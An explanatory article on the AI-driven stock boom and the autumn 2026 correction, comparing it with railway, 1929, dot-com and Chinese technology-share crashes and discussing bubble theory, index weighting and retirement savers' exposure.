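# If the AI stock boom reverses: past technology bubbles, the exposure of ordinary savers, and public anger after crashes

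## The AI stock boom and the fall of November 2026

The AI stock boom is the steep rise, from about the start of 2023, in the prices of shares whose value depends largely on expected spending on artificial intelligence or on revenue from it. The companies behind these AI stocks design and make chips, build and power data centres, rent out computing, or develop AI models. The best known is Nvidia, an American chip designer. Its share price rose by roughly 239%, 171% and 39% in three successive years, according to the Associated Press's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Together, these gains took the price to nearly thirteen times its starting level. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. By 20 November it had fallen 11.6%, in a decline led by AI stocks, and by early December it had regained part of the loss.

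Many of the people with money in these shares did not choose them, but save for retirement in funds that buy the whole market. A few technology companies now make up a large part of that market, so a fall in their share prices also reduces the savings of households with no opinion about AI.

### Shares, indexes and retirement accounts

A share is a small piece of ownership in a company. It entitles the holder to a proportional part of whatever the company pays its owners in future, whether as dividends, as purchases of its own shares, or as the proceeds of a sale. Nobody knows those payments in advance, so the price reflects what investors expect them to be, marked down because the money comes later and may not come at all. In the simplest textbook case the payments grow at a steady rate forever, and the price is

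price = D ÷ (r − g)

where D is next year's payment, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the growth rate they expect. With a payment of $1, a required return of 8% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth about $33. If investors lower their growth estimate to 4%, it is worth $25. A quarter of the value has gone, although the company is earning exactly what it earned before. A rise in the required return from 8% to 9% does the same damage. That is why market reporters keep returning to two things, profits and interest rates: when government bonds pay more, investors demand more from shares as well.

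A company's market value, or capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. The S&P 500 weights each company by its capitalisation, so the index's change on a given day is the weighted average of its members' changes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*, cites figures from the broker Charles Schwab that put the ten largest companies at about 39% of the index and the five largest, all technology companies, at 29%. If those five fell by 20% and nothing else moved, the index would fall by 5.8%. The same fall in five average companies from the remaining 495 would lower the index by about 0.14%.

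So the index can fall on a day when most shares rise. On 4 December 2026, the S&P 500 was down 1.5% with an hour of trading left, although more of its members had risen than fallen, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Most market reports also include two other indexes. The Nasdaq Composite covers the shares that trade on the Nasdaq exchange and is heavily weighted towards technology. The Dow Jones Industrial Average follows thirty large companies and is less weighted towards technology.

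An index fund holds stocks in the same proportions as the index it follows, and its managers don't judge whether a stock is cheap or expensive. If one company's stock price doubles while the others stay flat, its weight in the fund roughly doubles too, without the fund buying any more shares. In this way, years of rising prices have made AI stocks a larger part of ordinary people's savings. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund had $29,000 in five companies.

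Americans often own such funds through a 401(k), a workplace retirement account. Workers pay in part of their wages, employers often add something, and the worker chooses from a menu of funds. Unlike a traditional pension, which provides a set income, a 401(k) has a balance that rises and falls with its investments, and the worker bears any loss. A common choice is a target-date fund, which mixes shares and bonds and moves towards bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. A worker who expects to retire in 2060 would hold mostly shares in such a fund, while one retiring in 2027 would hold far fewer.

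### Booms, bubbles and drawdowns

A boom is a large, fast rise in share prices, and a reversal is a later large fall from which prices do not soon recover. A drawdown is the percentage fall from a peak to a later low. By convention, a fall of at least 10% from a recent high is a correction and a fall of at least 20% is a bear market, though these thresholds have no theoretical basis. Returning to the peak takes a larger percentage rise than the fall, so after a drawdown of 11.6%, prices must rise 13.1%.

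A "bubble" is a boom in which prices exceed what the expected profits can justify, so anyone who uses the word is making a claim about profits as well as prices. In the example above, a rise in expected growth from 4% to 5% lifts the share from $25 to $33. An onlooker cannot tell from the price whether investors have learned something true about the company or have talked each other into expecting faster growth. To show that the rise was a bubble, one would have to show that the growth estimate was unreasonable when investors made it, or that buyers did not believe it and were counting on selling at a higher price.

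A crash does not fully settle whether the earlier prices were reasonable, because investors can lose money on a sensible bet on a new technology, or pay far too much and be saved by luck. Economists still argue over how much of the rise in internet shares before the dot-com crash of 2000 was folly.

### The market from October to December 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). It had risen about 14% since the start of the year. Ten of the index's eleven sectors rose that day, and Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion. But The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reported 61 Nasdaq shares at new highs and 182 at new lows on a day when the Nasdaq index set a record. The Dow was still about 5% below its August high. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi,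 head of equities at the Swiss bank UBS, wrote that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed", though she remained confident in AI as an investment.

The first very bad day was Thursday 5 November, when the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since President Trump's tariff announcements in April 2025, and the Nasdaq fell 5.5%. Nvidia lost 9.3% and its rival Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) lost 17.3%. GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment to data centres, lost 7.5%. Buyers then came back for several days. On 13 November the S&P 500 closed at 7,561.67, only 3.3% below the record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

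By then the index had begun a run of seven losing days, its longest since early 2020. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the run ended on Friday 20 November with a fall of 3.7% to 6,910.39. The index lost 8.6% over the week and closed 11.6% below its record, its first correction since March 2025. An index of chip companies fell 10.7% that day and Nvidia fell 13.8%, while the main Japanese and South Korean indexes each fell more than 5%. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had first sold shares to the public only the day before, at $83 each, in the largest such offering ever. Its shares reached $115.10 on Thursday and closed at $88.30 on Friday. Most shares outside technology rose, including those of the cereal maker General Mills.

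On Monday 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the co-founder and chief executive who had resigned earlier that month. The company's shares rose 31.5% and the S&P 500 gained 4.73%, its best day since April 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). The rise added about $950 billion to Nvidia's market value, which implies that the company was worth about $3 trillion at Friday's close, roughly half its value on 6 October. The S&P 500 had fallen by less than an eighth over the same period.

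On 25 November the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% during the day but closed only 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). The swing illustrates why traders measure corrections on closing prices. By Friday the index was up 5.6% for the week, its strongest week since April 2025, but it was still heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). A gain on the last day of the month did not erase November's loss.

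Stock prices rose slightly at the start of December and fell again on Friday 4 December. The S&P 500 lost 1.47% that day and closed at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). This was almost the same as its close a week earlier, 7,297.49.

| Close on | S&P 500 | Change since 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | Change since 6 October | Dow Jones | Change since 6 October |
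|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.93 | – | 27,599.79 | – | 51,521.28 | – |
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | −3.3% | 25,136.27 | −8.9% | 52,347.55 | +1.6% |
| 20 November | 6,910.39 | −11.6% | 22,617.73 | −18.1% | 48,147.33 | −6.5% |
| 23 November | 7,237.17 | −7.4% | 24,089.56 | −12.7% | 49,595.31 | −3.7% |
| 27 November | 7,297.49 | −6.7% | 24,129.50 | −12.6% | 50,774.94 | −1.4% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −6.7% | 24,186.78 | −12.4% | 50,760.79 | −1.5% |

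Indexes with a larger share of technology stocks have done worse. On 13 November the Dow was higher than on the day of the S&P 500's record, while the Nasdaq had already lost almost 9%. A week later the Nasdaq was close to a bear market.

As of early December 2026, the fall in the S&P 500 was a correction. From its level on 4 December, the index would have to fall about another 14%, closing below about 6,255, to enter a bear market, or rise about 7% to set a new record. Either could happen, and neither the fall nor the partial recovery is good evidence about which will.

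### The reasons given at the time

Reporters write market stories within hours of the close, and often before it. They ask a few strategists and fund managers what happened and match the day's news to the day's prices. The resulting explanations are informed, and some are probably right, but nobody can test them by rerunning the day without the news. Five explanations recur in the coverage of these two months.

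The broadest explanation for the fall is doubt about whether spending on AI will be profitable. Troise and Veiga reported worries that AI companies' market values and heavy spending were unjustified. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told them that investors were giving up the idea that these companies could spend without limit and hold up the market. He did not think the wider bull market that began in October 2022 was over. This explanation fits the pattern of losses, since chipmakers and power suppliers fell together while food companies rose, but it is vague enough to fit almost any drop in technology shares.

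Interest rates explain the fall less well. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had begun raising its rate to fight inflation, and by late November traders were almost certain of another rise in December. More expensive borrowing could slow the building of data centres, and higher rates push down share prices generally. But the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from about 5.3% on the day of the October record to 4.93% on 20 November, when shares were at their lowest. Part of that decline may be an effect of the sell-off, because frightened investors buy government bonds. A data-centre builder's borrowing costs can also rise while the government's fall. Even so, the fall in shares was not simply a response to rising rates.

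Another possible cause was the midterm elections of 3 November, which Democrats won nationwide. Candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction won at both federal and state level. The Associated Press reported that the result raised the possibility of forced pauses in construction, which would mean fewer orders for chips and power equipment. The timing weakens this explanation, because the S&P 500 had its best day in three months on 4 November and the plunge came a day later. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for AI, but it seems at least as likely that the election became a reason for selling once selling had started.

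There is better evidence that events at Nvidia contributed to the fall. Huang came under scrutiny after some of the company's most advanced chips ended up in China, and the shares lost more than a quarter of their value between the start of the scandal and 20 November. They moved by almost a third on the morning the board announced his return, and few market moves can be tied so clearly to one event. But the scandal can't explain the whole fall. AMD, a competitor that might have gained from the trouble in Nvidia's boardroom, fell 13.3% on 20 November, almost exactly as much as Nvidia did, so something was pulling down chipmakers as a group.

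The fifth explanation concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 4 December, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (The Brussels Times, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target. The figure had barely changed in two months. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day's trading in Tokyo, which the Associated Press blamed partly on the revenue report. In New York there was other bad news too. Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, senators had questioned Huang the day before, and employers had unexpectedly cut jobs in November. Any estimate of how much each contributed to the day's fall is a guess.

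Some traders offered reasons that had little to do with AI. Jamie Cox of Harris Financial Group told Reuters after the rebound that investors had sold so heavily that "a bounce was inevitable". Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management said fast-moving investors had cut bets on technology made with borrowed money and might now have to buy back in. If they are right, part of both the fall and the rebound came from how investors had financed their positions, and that part is weak evidence about the technology's prospects.

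### Whether the boom is a bubble

The case against calling the AI boom a bubble rests on profits. Investors often judge shares by the forward price-to-earnings ratio, which is the price divided by the profits that analysts forecast for the coming year. In a bubble, this ratio usually climbs as prices rise faster than earnings, but in 2026 it fell. Forecast profits for the S&P 500 rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, two weeks after the record high, while the index rose 13.3%, according to figures from the investment research firm Yardeni Research in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). Investors were therefore paying 13.5% less for each dollar of expected profit than at the start of the year (1.133 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 0.865).

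Actual results were strong as well. The data company FactSet estimated that S&P 500 profits grew 29% in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Earnings Beat Rate Tops Historical Averages, but Surprise Margins Lag* (2026), and 84% of the companies that had reported by mid-October beat analysts' estimates. Before the earnings season began, analysts expected technology profits to rise 66.5%.

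These numbers show that share prices did not outpace earnings during 2026, but a falling ratio may still be high. An index-wide ratio is also an imprecise measure of AI stocks because it includes every other sector. The largest expected rise in third-quarter profits, 114.7%, was in energy, in a year when war with Iran had driven up the price of oil.

The more serious worry is that the profits themselves may not last. When a technology company buys Nvidia's chips for a data centre, Nvidia records the revenue immediately, and much of it becomes profit. The buyer spreads the cost over several years, as accounting rules allow for equipment. A building boom therefore lifts suppliers' earnings before the buyers have recorded most of the cost, and analysts who expect the boom to continue will forecast more of the same. If buyers decide that AI is not earning enough to justify the spending, orders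 will fall, followed by suppliers' profits and then the forecasts. The price-to-earnings ratio that looked modest in October would then turn out to have relied on earnings figures that were too high. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) describes investors' concern that the big investments in AI may not produce enough profit to support share prices.

Analysts expected fourth-quarter profits to grow 23.6% at the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) and 30.6% at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, according to EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500's Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026). It would be the first quarter since late 2022 in which the 493 grew faster. Optimists can read this as proof that American profits no longer depend on a few giants, but the figure does not separate AI companies from the rest,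 because the 493 include AMD, Broadcom and Micron, which all sell chips to the same data centres.

The drawdown does little to settle the question, because a fall of this size could reflect either a modest change in expectations about a sound business or the first stage of a collapse. In the simple formula above, lowering expected long-run growth from 5% to 4.6% cuts the price by almost 12%, about as much as the S&P 500 lost. The disagreement is about whether the people and companies that use AI will pay enough for it, soon enough, to cover the cost of the chips and buildings. OpenAI's flat autumn is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on this, and it covers two months at one company.

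## Three earlier technology booms and one recent AI crash

Investors in railways in the 1840s, radio and electric power in the 1920s, and the internet in the 1990s also had to guess whether customers would pay enough, soon enough, to cover the cost of building. These technologies all eventually spread about as widely as their promoters had promised. But people who bought shares near the peak could still lose half their money or more, and sometimes waited decades for prices to recover. Chinese AI shares fell by a similar amount in the second half of 2026.

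| Shares | Peak | Low | Drawdown | Return to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railway shares | August 1845 | April 1850 | 66% | Date uncertain |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | September 1929 | July 1932 | 89% | November 1954 |
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 | October 2002 | 78% | April 2015 |
| S&P 500 | March 2000 | October 2002 | 49% | May 2007 |
| STAR 50 (Chinese technology) | June 2026 | Late October 2026, latest figure | About 40% | Not by late October 2026 |

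The American figures leave out both dividends, which shorten the wait for an investor who holds on, and inflation, which usually lengthens it.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, between Liverpool and Manchester. Hauling coal a dozen miles by road could double its price, so manufacturers and towns had good reason to want more lines. By 1843 about 2,000 miles of track linked most of the large cities, and many people thought the network was nearly complete. Then harvests improved, interest rates fell and the existing railways raised their dividends. Parliament, which had to approve every line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Private individuals put up nearly all the money. In 1847 they spent about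 £44 million on railways, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million.

New railway companies sold partly paid shares, so investors paid only a deposit at first and promised the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. Campbell (2011), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, assembled prices for 868 railway securities from 1843 to 1850 and found that during the boom the average deposit was less than 10% of what the buyer would eventually owe.

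This worked much like buying with borrowed money. Leaving aside interest and dividends,

price of a partly paid share ≈ price of the same share fully paid − calls still to come

Suppose a share costs £50 in total and the buyer has paid £5 so far. If investors value the fully paid share at £50, the partly paid one is worth £5. If they raise their valuation by 10%, to £55, the partly paid share is worth £10 and the buyer has doubled their money. If they lower it by 10%, to £45, the partly paid share is worth nothing. After a 20% fall, the buyer still owes £45 for a share worth £40.

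Campbell found that market prices followed this relationship closely. People who subscribed to a new company and sold on its first day of trading made an average of 76% in 1844 and 107% in 1845, after subtracting that day's movement in railway shares generally. These returns were high mostly because subscribers had paid only a small deposit, and they would have been modest if subscribers had paid the full price at the start.

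At the market's peak, almost 200 new railways had shares on the stock exchange, but all the deposits together would have paid for fewer than twenty of them. As building began, one company after another called on its shareholders to pay further instalments, and share prices dropped substantially in the weeks when these calls fell due. If a shareholder was two months late, the company could sue or declare the share forfeit. Investors defaulted more often when the instalment was larger than the value of the share they would get by paying it. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that partly paid shares amplified the boom in new companies because so many schemes could raise money at once. They may not have made the shares too expensive, though. Campbell found no sign that investors were overpaying for the new railways relative to companies in other industries, possibly because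 promoters issued new shares so quickly.

Railway shares peaked on 8 August 1845. They had fallen 18% by the end of November and kept falling for more than four years, to a low 66% below the peak, according to the index in Campbell and Turner (2012), *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York and North Midland Railway, originally priced at £50. They had once traded at £120, but by late 1849 they traded at £20.

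Campbell and Turner found little support for the traditional story that widows, clergymen and poor clerks bought railway shares without understanding them. They examined two lists, printed by Parliament, of people who had subscribed to new lines. Women and clergymen pledged only 1.2% of the capital and manual workers about 0.1%, while merchants pledged 31%, and gentlemen, military officers and nobles 34%. Nearly a third of the Scottish subscribers also appear as shareholders of Scottish banks, so they were not new to shares. Directors of established railways, who knew the business best, supplied 15% of the money.

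Odlyzko thinks investors in British railways suffered from a collective delusion, and his evidence is a calculation they could have done themselves. The railways took in £6 million in 1845. He calculates that revenue would have had to reach about £60 million by 1850 or 1852, more than a tenth of national output, to give investors the returns they hoped for on the mileage they were funding. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Charles Darwin and the philosopher John Stuart Mill were among the investors who overlooked how much revenue the railways would need.

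These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Campbell and Turner show that most of the capital came from people with experience of business or investing, but such people could still be wrong. A merchant could sensibly judge that his town needed a line without asking whether the country could support all the lines at once. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2015) similarly finds that investors forecast short-term changes in dividends well but failed to foresee the longer-term ones.

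The parliamentary lists also probably understate the number of small investors. The second list, from the height of the boom, leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, and neither list records people who bought from the original subscribers. The shareholder registers of the Great Western Railway, an established company, fill part of that gap. Campbell and Turner used them to estimate the chance of being among the losers, which was about 51% for a woman and 42% for a man after allowing for other differences. Inexperienced investors were also more likely to lose. On this evidence, they didn't drive the boom, but they fared worse than the merchants.

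Much of the enthusiasm for railways proved justified, but several decades late. By the early 1860s the more successful companies were earning what investors had expected in the 1840s, though their profitability declined again from the 1870s. Annual revenue reached £109 million in 1905. The network peaked in the early 1920s at about 24,000 miles, within the range that enthusiasts in 1845 had expected by 1851.

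### Radio and electricity in the 1920s

Commercial radio broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and by 1930 about 40% of households owned a radio. The share of homes with electricity roughly doubled over the same decade, to about two-thirds. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which sold radios and helped found the first national broadcasting network, was a favourite of many investors. Its share price rose about fivefold between March 1928 and September 1929, although it had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. The Dow rose about sixfold between August 1921 and its peak of 381.17 on 3 September 1929.

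Much of the buying relied on debt. An investor who bought "on margin" paid part of the price and borrowed the rest from a broker, with the shares as security. If half the price is borrowed, a 20% fall in the share price costs the investor 40% of his own money, and the broker will demand more cash or sell the shares. By the autumn of 1929, loans to brokers had passed $8 billion.

Electricity companies added debt of their own. Many belonged to holding companies, which belonged to other holding companies. An essay in American Heritage explains that the aim was to control many operating companies with very little money. With three layers, each half funded by debt, $1 at the top controls $8 of power stations and wires. If those assets lose an eighth of their value, the owner at the top loses everything. Bierman, a finance scholar at Cornell University, thinks the crash began with utility shares.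 Bad news about utility regulation arrived in October 1929, and the shares fell sharply. Investors who had bought on margin then had to sell, and the panic spread to all shares.

Far fewer people owned shares than do today. A Senate committee later counted about 1.5 million customers of stockbrokers, in a country of about 120 million people, and only around 600,000 of them had margin accounts. It is harder to establish whether inexperienced newcomers drove up the prices of popular shares. If they had, those prices should have moved together more than the companies' businesses would explain. White and Rappoport tested for this in *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* and found that such movement increased significantly during the boom. But it was present before the boom and typical of the early 1930s too, so it is not unique to booms.

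The Dow fell 13% on 28 October 1929 and 12% the next day. By mid-November it was 48% below its peak. It then rose 48% in five months. Anyone who bought at the top of that rebound, in April 1930, had lost 86% by July 1932. RCA fell about 98% from its high. The Dow did not close above its 1929 peak until 1954, although investors recovered their losses considerably sooner after accounting for dividends and the steep fall in consumer prices in the early 1930s.

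The 89% fall does not settle whether prices in 1929 were too high. Bierman writes that the crash helped to bring on the Depression, which then kept share prices low, and that many people took this as proof of earlier folly. With better economic policy, some of those 1929 forecasts might have come true. In *Was there a bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, Rappoport and White avoid hindsight by looking at what lenders charged before the crash. The extra interest on loans secured by shares behaved as one would expect if lenders feared that a bubble might burst. This is good evidence that lenders were worried, though they could have feared a crash for reasons other than a bubble.

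Radio kept spreading throughout the slump. By 1940 more than 80% of American households had one.

### The internet in the 1990s

Investors in the late 1990s expected shopping, news and telephone calls to move online, and over the following twenty years much of that happened. Two kinds of company raised money on this expectation. Young internet firms sold shares, first to venture capital funds and then to the public. *Caution and Opportunity* (Wu, 2025) puts the venture money at more than $100 billion. Telecommunications companies spent over $100 billion more on laying fibre-optic cable across the United States, according to the IEEE Communications Society's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). The data company Haver Analytics writes that they paid for this capacity almost entirely with debt, long before revenue caught up. So when prices for network capacity collapsed,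 both lenders and shareholders lost money.

By this time about half of American households owned some shares, many of them through retirement accounts. Their losses depended heavily on which shares they held. The Nasdaq, full of young technology companies, had risen almost sevenfold since the start of 1995. The economist Dean Baker (2026) notes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* that it then lost almost 80% of its value, while the S&P 500 lost about half. A saver with $10,000 in each at the peak would have been left with about $2,200 in the Nasdaq and $5,100 in the S&P 500.

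Diversification reduced investors' losses, but stocks outside technology fell too. Technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500 at its peak. If they fell by 80%, they account for roughly 26 percentage points of the index's 49-point fall, and the other two-thirds of the index must have fallen by about a third. Baker notes that even the carmaker General Motors and the restaurant chain McDonald's took large losses. The S&P 500 regained its peak in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis pushed it down again. The Nasdaq took fifteen years to regain its own peak.

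Cisco Systems, which makes the equipment that directs traffic across the internet, was among the winners. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, at around $550 billion. Its profit that financial year was about $2.7 billion, so investors were paying some 200 times earnings. By October 2002 the share price had dropped from $80 to less than $9. Cisco grew with the internet, and by 2025 its yearly profit had almost quadrupled, to about $10 billion, but its share price did not close above its old peak until December 2025.

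Even then, Cisco as a whole was worth only a little over $300 billion. Investors were paying about 30 times earnings, and a fourfold rise in profit was not enough to offset the drop in the multiple. The share price had recovered because Cisco had spent years buying back shares, so each remaining share represented a larger piece of the company. Cisco had also paid dividends since 2011. People who bought in March 2000 had been right about both the technology and the company, but they had waited a quarter of a century to get their money back.

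Amazon's patient shareholders did better. Its shares lost more than 90%, passed their old high in 2009 and then rose enormously. But nobody in 1999 could be sure which online shop would succeed as Amazon did, and Wu reports that more than half of the listed dot-com companies went bankrupt or disappeared. The public could not yet buy shares in some of the biggest winners. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, the year Facebook was founded, so a large part of the profit from the internet went to people who bought after the crash.

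### Chinese AI shares in 2026

China's STAR 50 index tracks fifty large companies on the Shanghai exchange's board for technology firms, many of which design or make chips. *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the index rose about 75% between April and June 2026. At its peak on 30 June, investors were paying more than 80 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year. By 27 October, the index had fallen 40% and its companies had lost about $480 billion in market value, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026).

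A rise of 75% followed by a fall of 40% leaves an index about 5% above where it started (1.75 × 0.60 = 1.05), so the crash erased roughly three months of gains. Someone who had owned the index since March still had roughly their original investment, while someone who bought in late June needed a 67% rise to break even.

China's government wanted savers to help pay for the AI industry by buying shares, and state-backed funds were investors in companies such as the robot maker Unitree. Small investors, who dominate the Chinese market, took this as encouragement. They applied for 8,000 times as many Unitree shares as were available to them, and the price halved within about three months of the first day of trading. Shares in two chip designers, MetaX and Moore Threads, had risen by 700% and 400% on their first days of trading in 2025. Both share prices halved between July and October. Foreign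 investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan ($13.5 billion) through the Hong Kong trading link in the third quarter, more than half of what they had put in during the second.

Nobody has identified a clear trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. That threat probably explains part of the 60% fall in the shares of two makers of optical parts, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, since Washington was moving to shut them out of American data centres. It doesn't obviously explain why shares fell in companies that sell mainly within China.

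Falling profits don't explain the crash either, at least for the index as a whole. The STAR 50 had traded at nearly 250 times its companies' past year of earnings, and by late October the ratio was around 100. If the ratio and the index peaked together, the ratio fell by 60% while prices fell by 40%, so reported earnings rose by about half. Investors had been counting on a much larger increase. Chinese regulators had also been restraining the use of borrowed money, so prices can fall steeply without the kind of margin buying that Americans did in 1929.

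The damage spread beyond technology because AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares on the mainland and in Hong Kong, and 57% of trading. *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) reports that mainland shares lost about $2.4 trillion in total from May to late October. The CSI 300 index of the biggest companies entered a bear market on 22 October.

It is too early to know what will happen to the companies. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, expects the crash to stop many of them from listing, which would leave less money for development. Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, predicts a price war among chipmakers. By contrast, Goldman Sachs put Innolight and the memory-chip maker CXMT on a list of recommended shares in October. Baker says Chinese AI models were gaining users around the world while the shares collapsed. He relies on a ranking from OpenRouter,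 a service developers use to access many different models, so his evidence covers only part of the market. If he is right, weak demand for Chinese AI was not the main problem.

### Profits, debt and ownership in today's AI companies

Profits did not always protect a company's shares in earlier crashes. The Great Western Railway was paying a dividend of 8% in 1845 and Cisco was highly profitable in 2000, but their shares fell along with the rest. People who defend today's prices often point out that the big AI companies make money, unlike most dot-com companies, but a better argument is that prices are much lower relative to earnings than in some earlier booms. In late October 2026 the Nasdaq 100, which holds the largest companies on that exchange, traded at about 30 times earnings, compared with around 200 for Cisco at its peak and nearly 250 for the STAR 50. American share prices therefore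 depend much less on optimism, provided that the earnings last.

Those earnings depend on construction, and Odlyzko's railway calculation can be roughly repeated for AI. Baker puts AI investment at close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American national output. To earn 8% on one year's spending, the owners would need $80 billion of profit a year after paying running costs and replacing worn-out equipment. Each further year of building at that rate would add another $80 billion to the annual profit needed. OpenAI's entire revenue, before any costs, was running at about $50 billion a year in November. The comparison is a little unfair because Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI through advertising and rented computing. But a year ago EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) described a gap between soaring profits at chipmakers and limited income from AI software, and that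 gap has not obviously closed.

Relative to the economy, AI investment is still smaller than British railway investment, which reached 6.7% of national output in 1847, by the estimate that Campbell uses. Railway track and fibre-optic cable stayed useful for decades, whereas data-centre chips may be out of date within a few years. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* treats the durability of investment as one factor in how much harm a bust does. The economist L. Randall Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects this boom to leave mostly waste. Wu is more hopeful about the buildings and power supply, which will probably outlast the first chips.

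Economists disagree more sharply about debt. Haver Analytics finds the telecoms precedent familiar, but thinks the AI boom still looks somewhat different from past excesses when business investment is compared with the overall financial balance of American companies. Wray thinks the finance looks fragile and compares it with the years before the 2008 crisis. Part of the worry is that AI companies are each other's customers, suppliers and investors. If a chipmaker invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on chips, the chipmaker reports a sale that it has indirectly paid for. Baker adds that some companies have taken on heavy lease commitments. Like the railway investors' uncalled capital, these are promises of future payment made while money is plentiful, which may come due when it is scarce.

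Share ownership is the biggest difference between the present and the older cases. The parliamentary list of 1845 contains fewer than 25,000 railway subscribers, and only a small minority of Americans bought shares in 1929. Today almost 60% of American households own shares, many of them through funds that buy the whole market. Wray calculates that Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI were together worth $17 trillion early in 2026, more than the whole American stock market at the dot-com peak. The American economy has roughly tripled in dollar terms since then, which makes the comparison much less striking. China is a poor guide to the effects of such wide ownership, because so many of its small investors picked their shares themselves.

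### The booms that nobody writes about

Historians chose the booms of the 1840s, 1929 and 2000 because prices collapsed, so these cases can show how a technology boom fails but not how often booms fail. Estimating that requires a list of booms chosen regardless of how they ended. The list would have to include booms that levelled off, or in which company earnings slowly caught up with share prices. These are less well known because they had no famous day of panic and few books were written about them.

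At least one large boom ended well. In the 1830s British investors funded an earlier set of railways, at a cost equivalent, as a share of the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States in 2010. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes this boom as both wildly speculative and profitable. At the end of 1841 it still looked like another burst bubble, and a railway newspaper that normally supported the industry admitted that almost any other investment would have paid better. Dividends then rose, and within about two years opinion had become favorable.

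Large booms can also escape attention. Britain's third railway boom, in the 1860s, added about as much track as the boom of the 1840s and also ended in a crash, but Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, calls it little known. The lesson about investors can also depend on which boom is studied. In *Riding the Bubble or Taken for a Ride?*, Quinn and Turner (2021) traced 12,000 shareholders in the British bicycle boom of the 1890s and found that the well-informed ones cut their holdings substantially. In the 1840s, by contrast, railway insiders had put large sums of their own money into the new lines.

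Investors in the 1840s remembered that railway shares had slumped after the boom of the 1830s and then recovered. Odlyzko thinks this memory is a large part of why they kept paying for new lines as share prices fell for four years.

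## Theory and statistics on how often booms end in crashes

The famous technology booms all ended in crashes, but *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) showed that prices could rise and fall in much the same way even if every investor were rational. The paper's model has become part of the debate about AI. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a conference on it in October 2025.

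### A rise and fall without foolish investors

The model has an old economy, which holds nearly all the capital, and a tiny new sector that uses a new technology. Nobody knows how the technology would affect productivity if everyone used it, and investors at first think it as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. They revise their estimate as they watch the new sector's results. If the estimate rises high enough to justify the cost and the risk, the whole economy switches permanently to the new technology.

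While the sector is small, uncertainty about its growth makes its shares more valuable. The share in the earlier example, which pays $1 next year, is worth about $33 if growth is certain to be 5%. If growth is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, it is worth either $25 or $50, which averages $37.50. Investors do not demand an extra return for this risk, because the sector is too small for its failure to affect their total wealth.

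Good news about the technology raises expected profits, which pushes the share price up. It also makes it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology, so that a later disappointment would hurt every company at once. Investors can't escape that risk by holding other shares, so they demand a higher return, which pushes the price down. The effect of higher expected profits is stronger at first, but close to adoption the effect of higher risk can outweigh it, so that more good news lowers the price.

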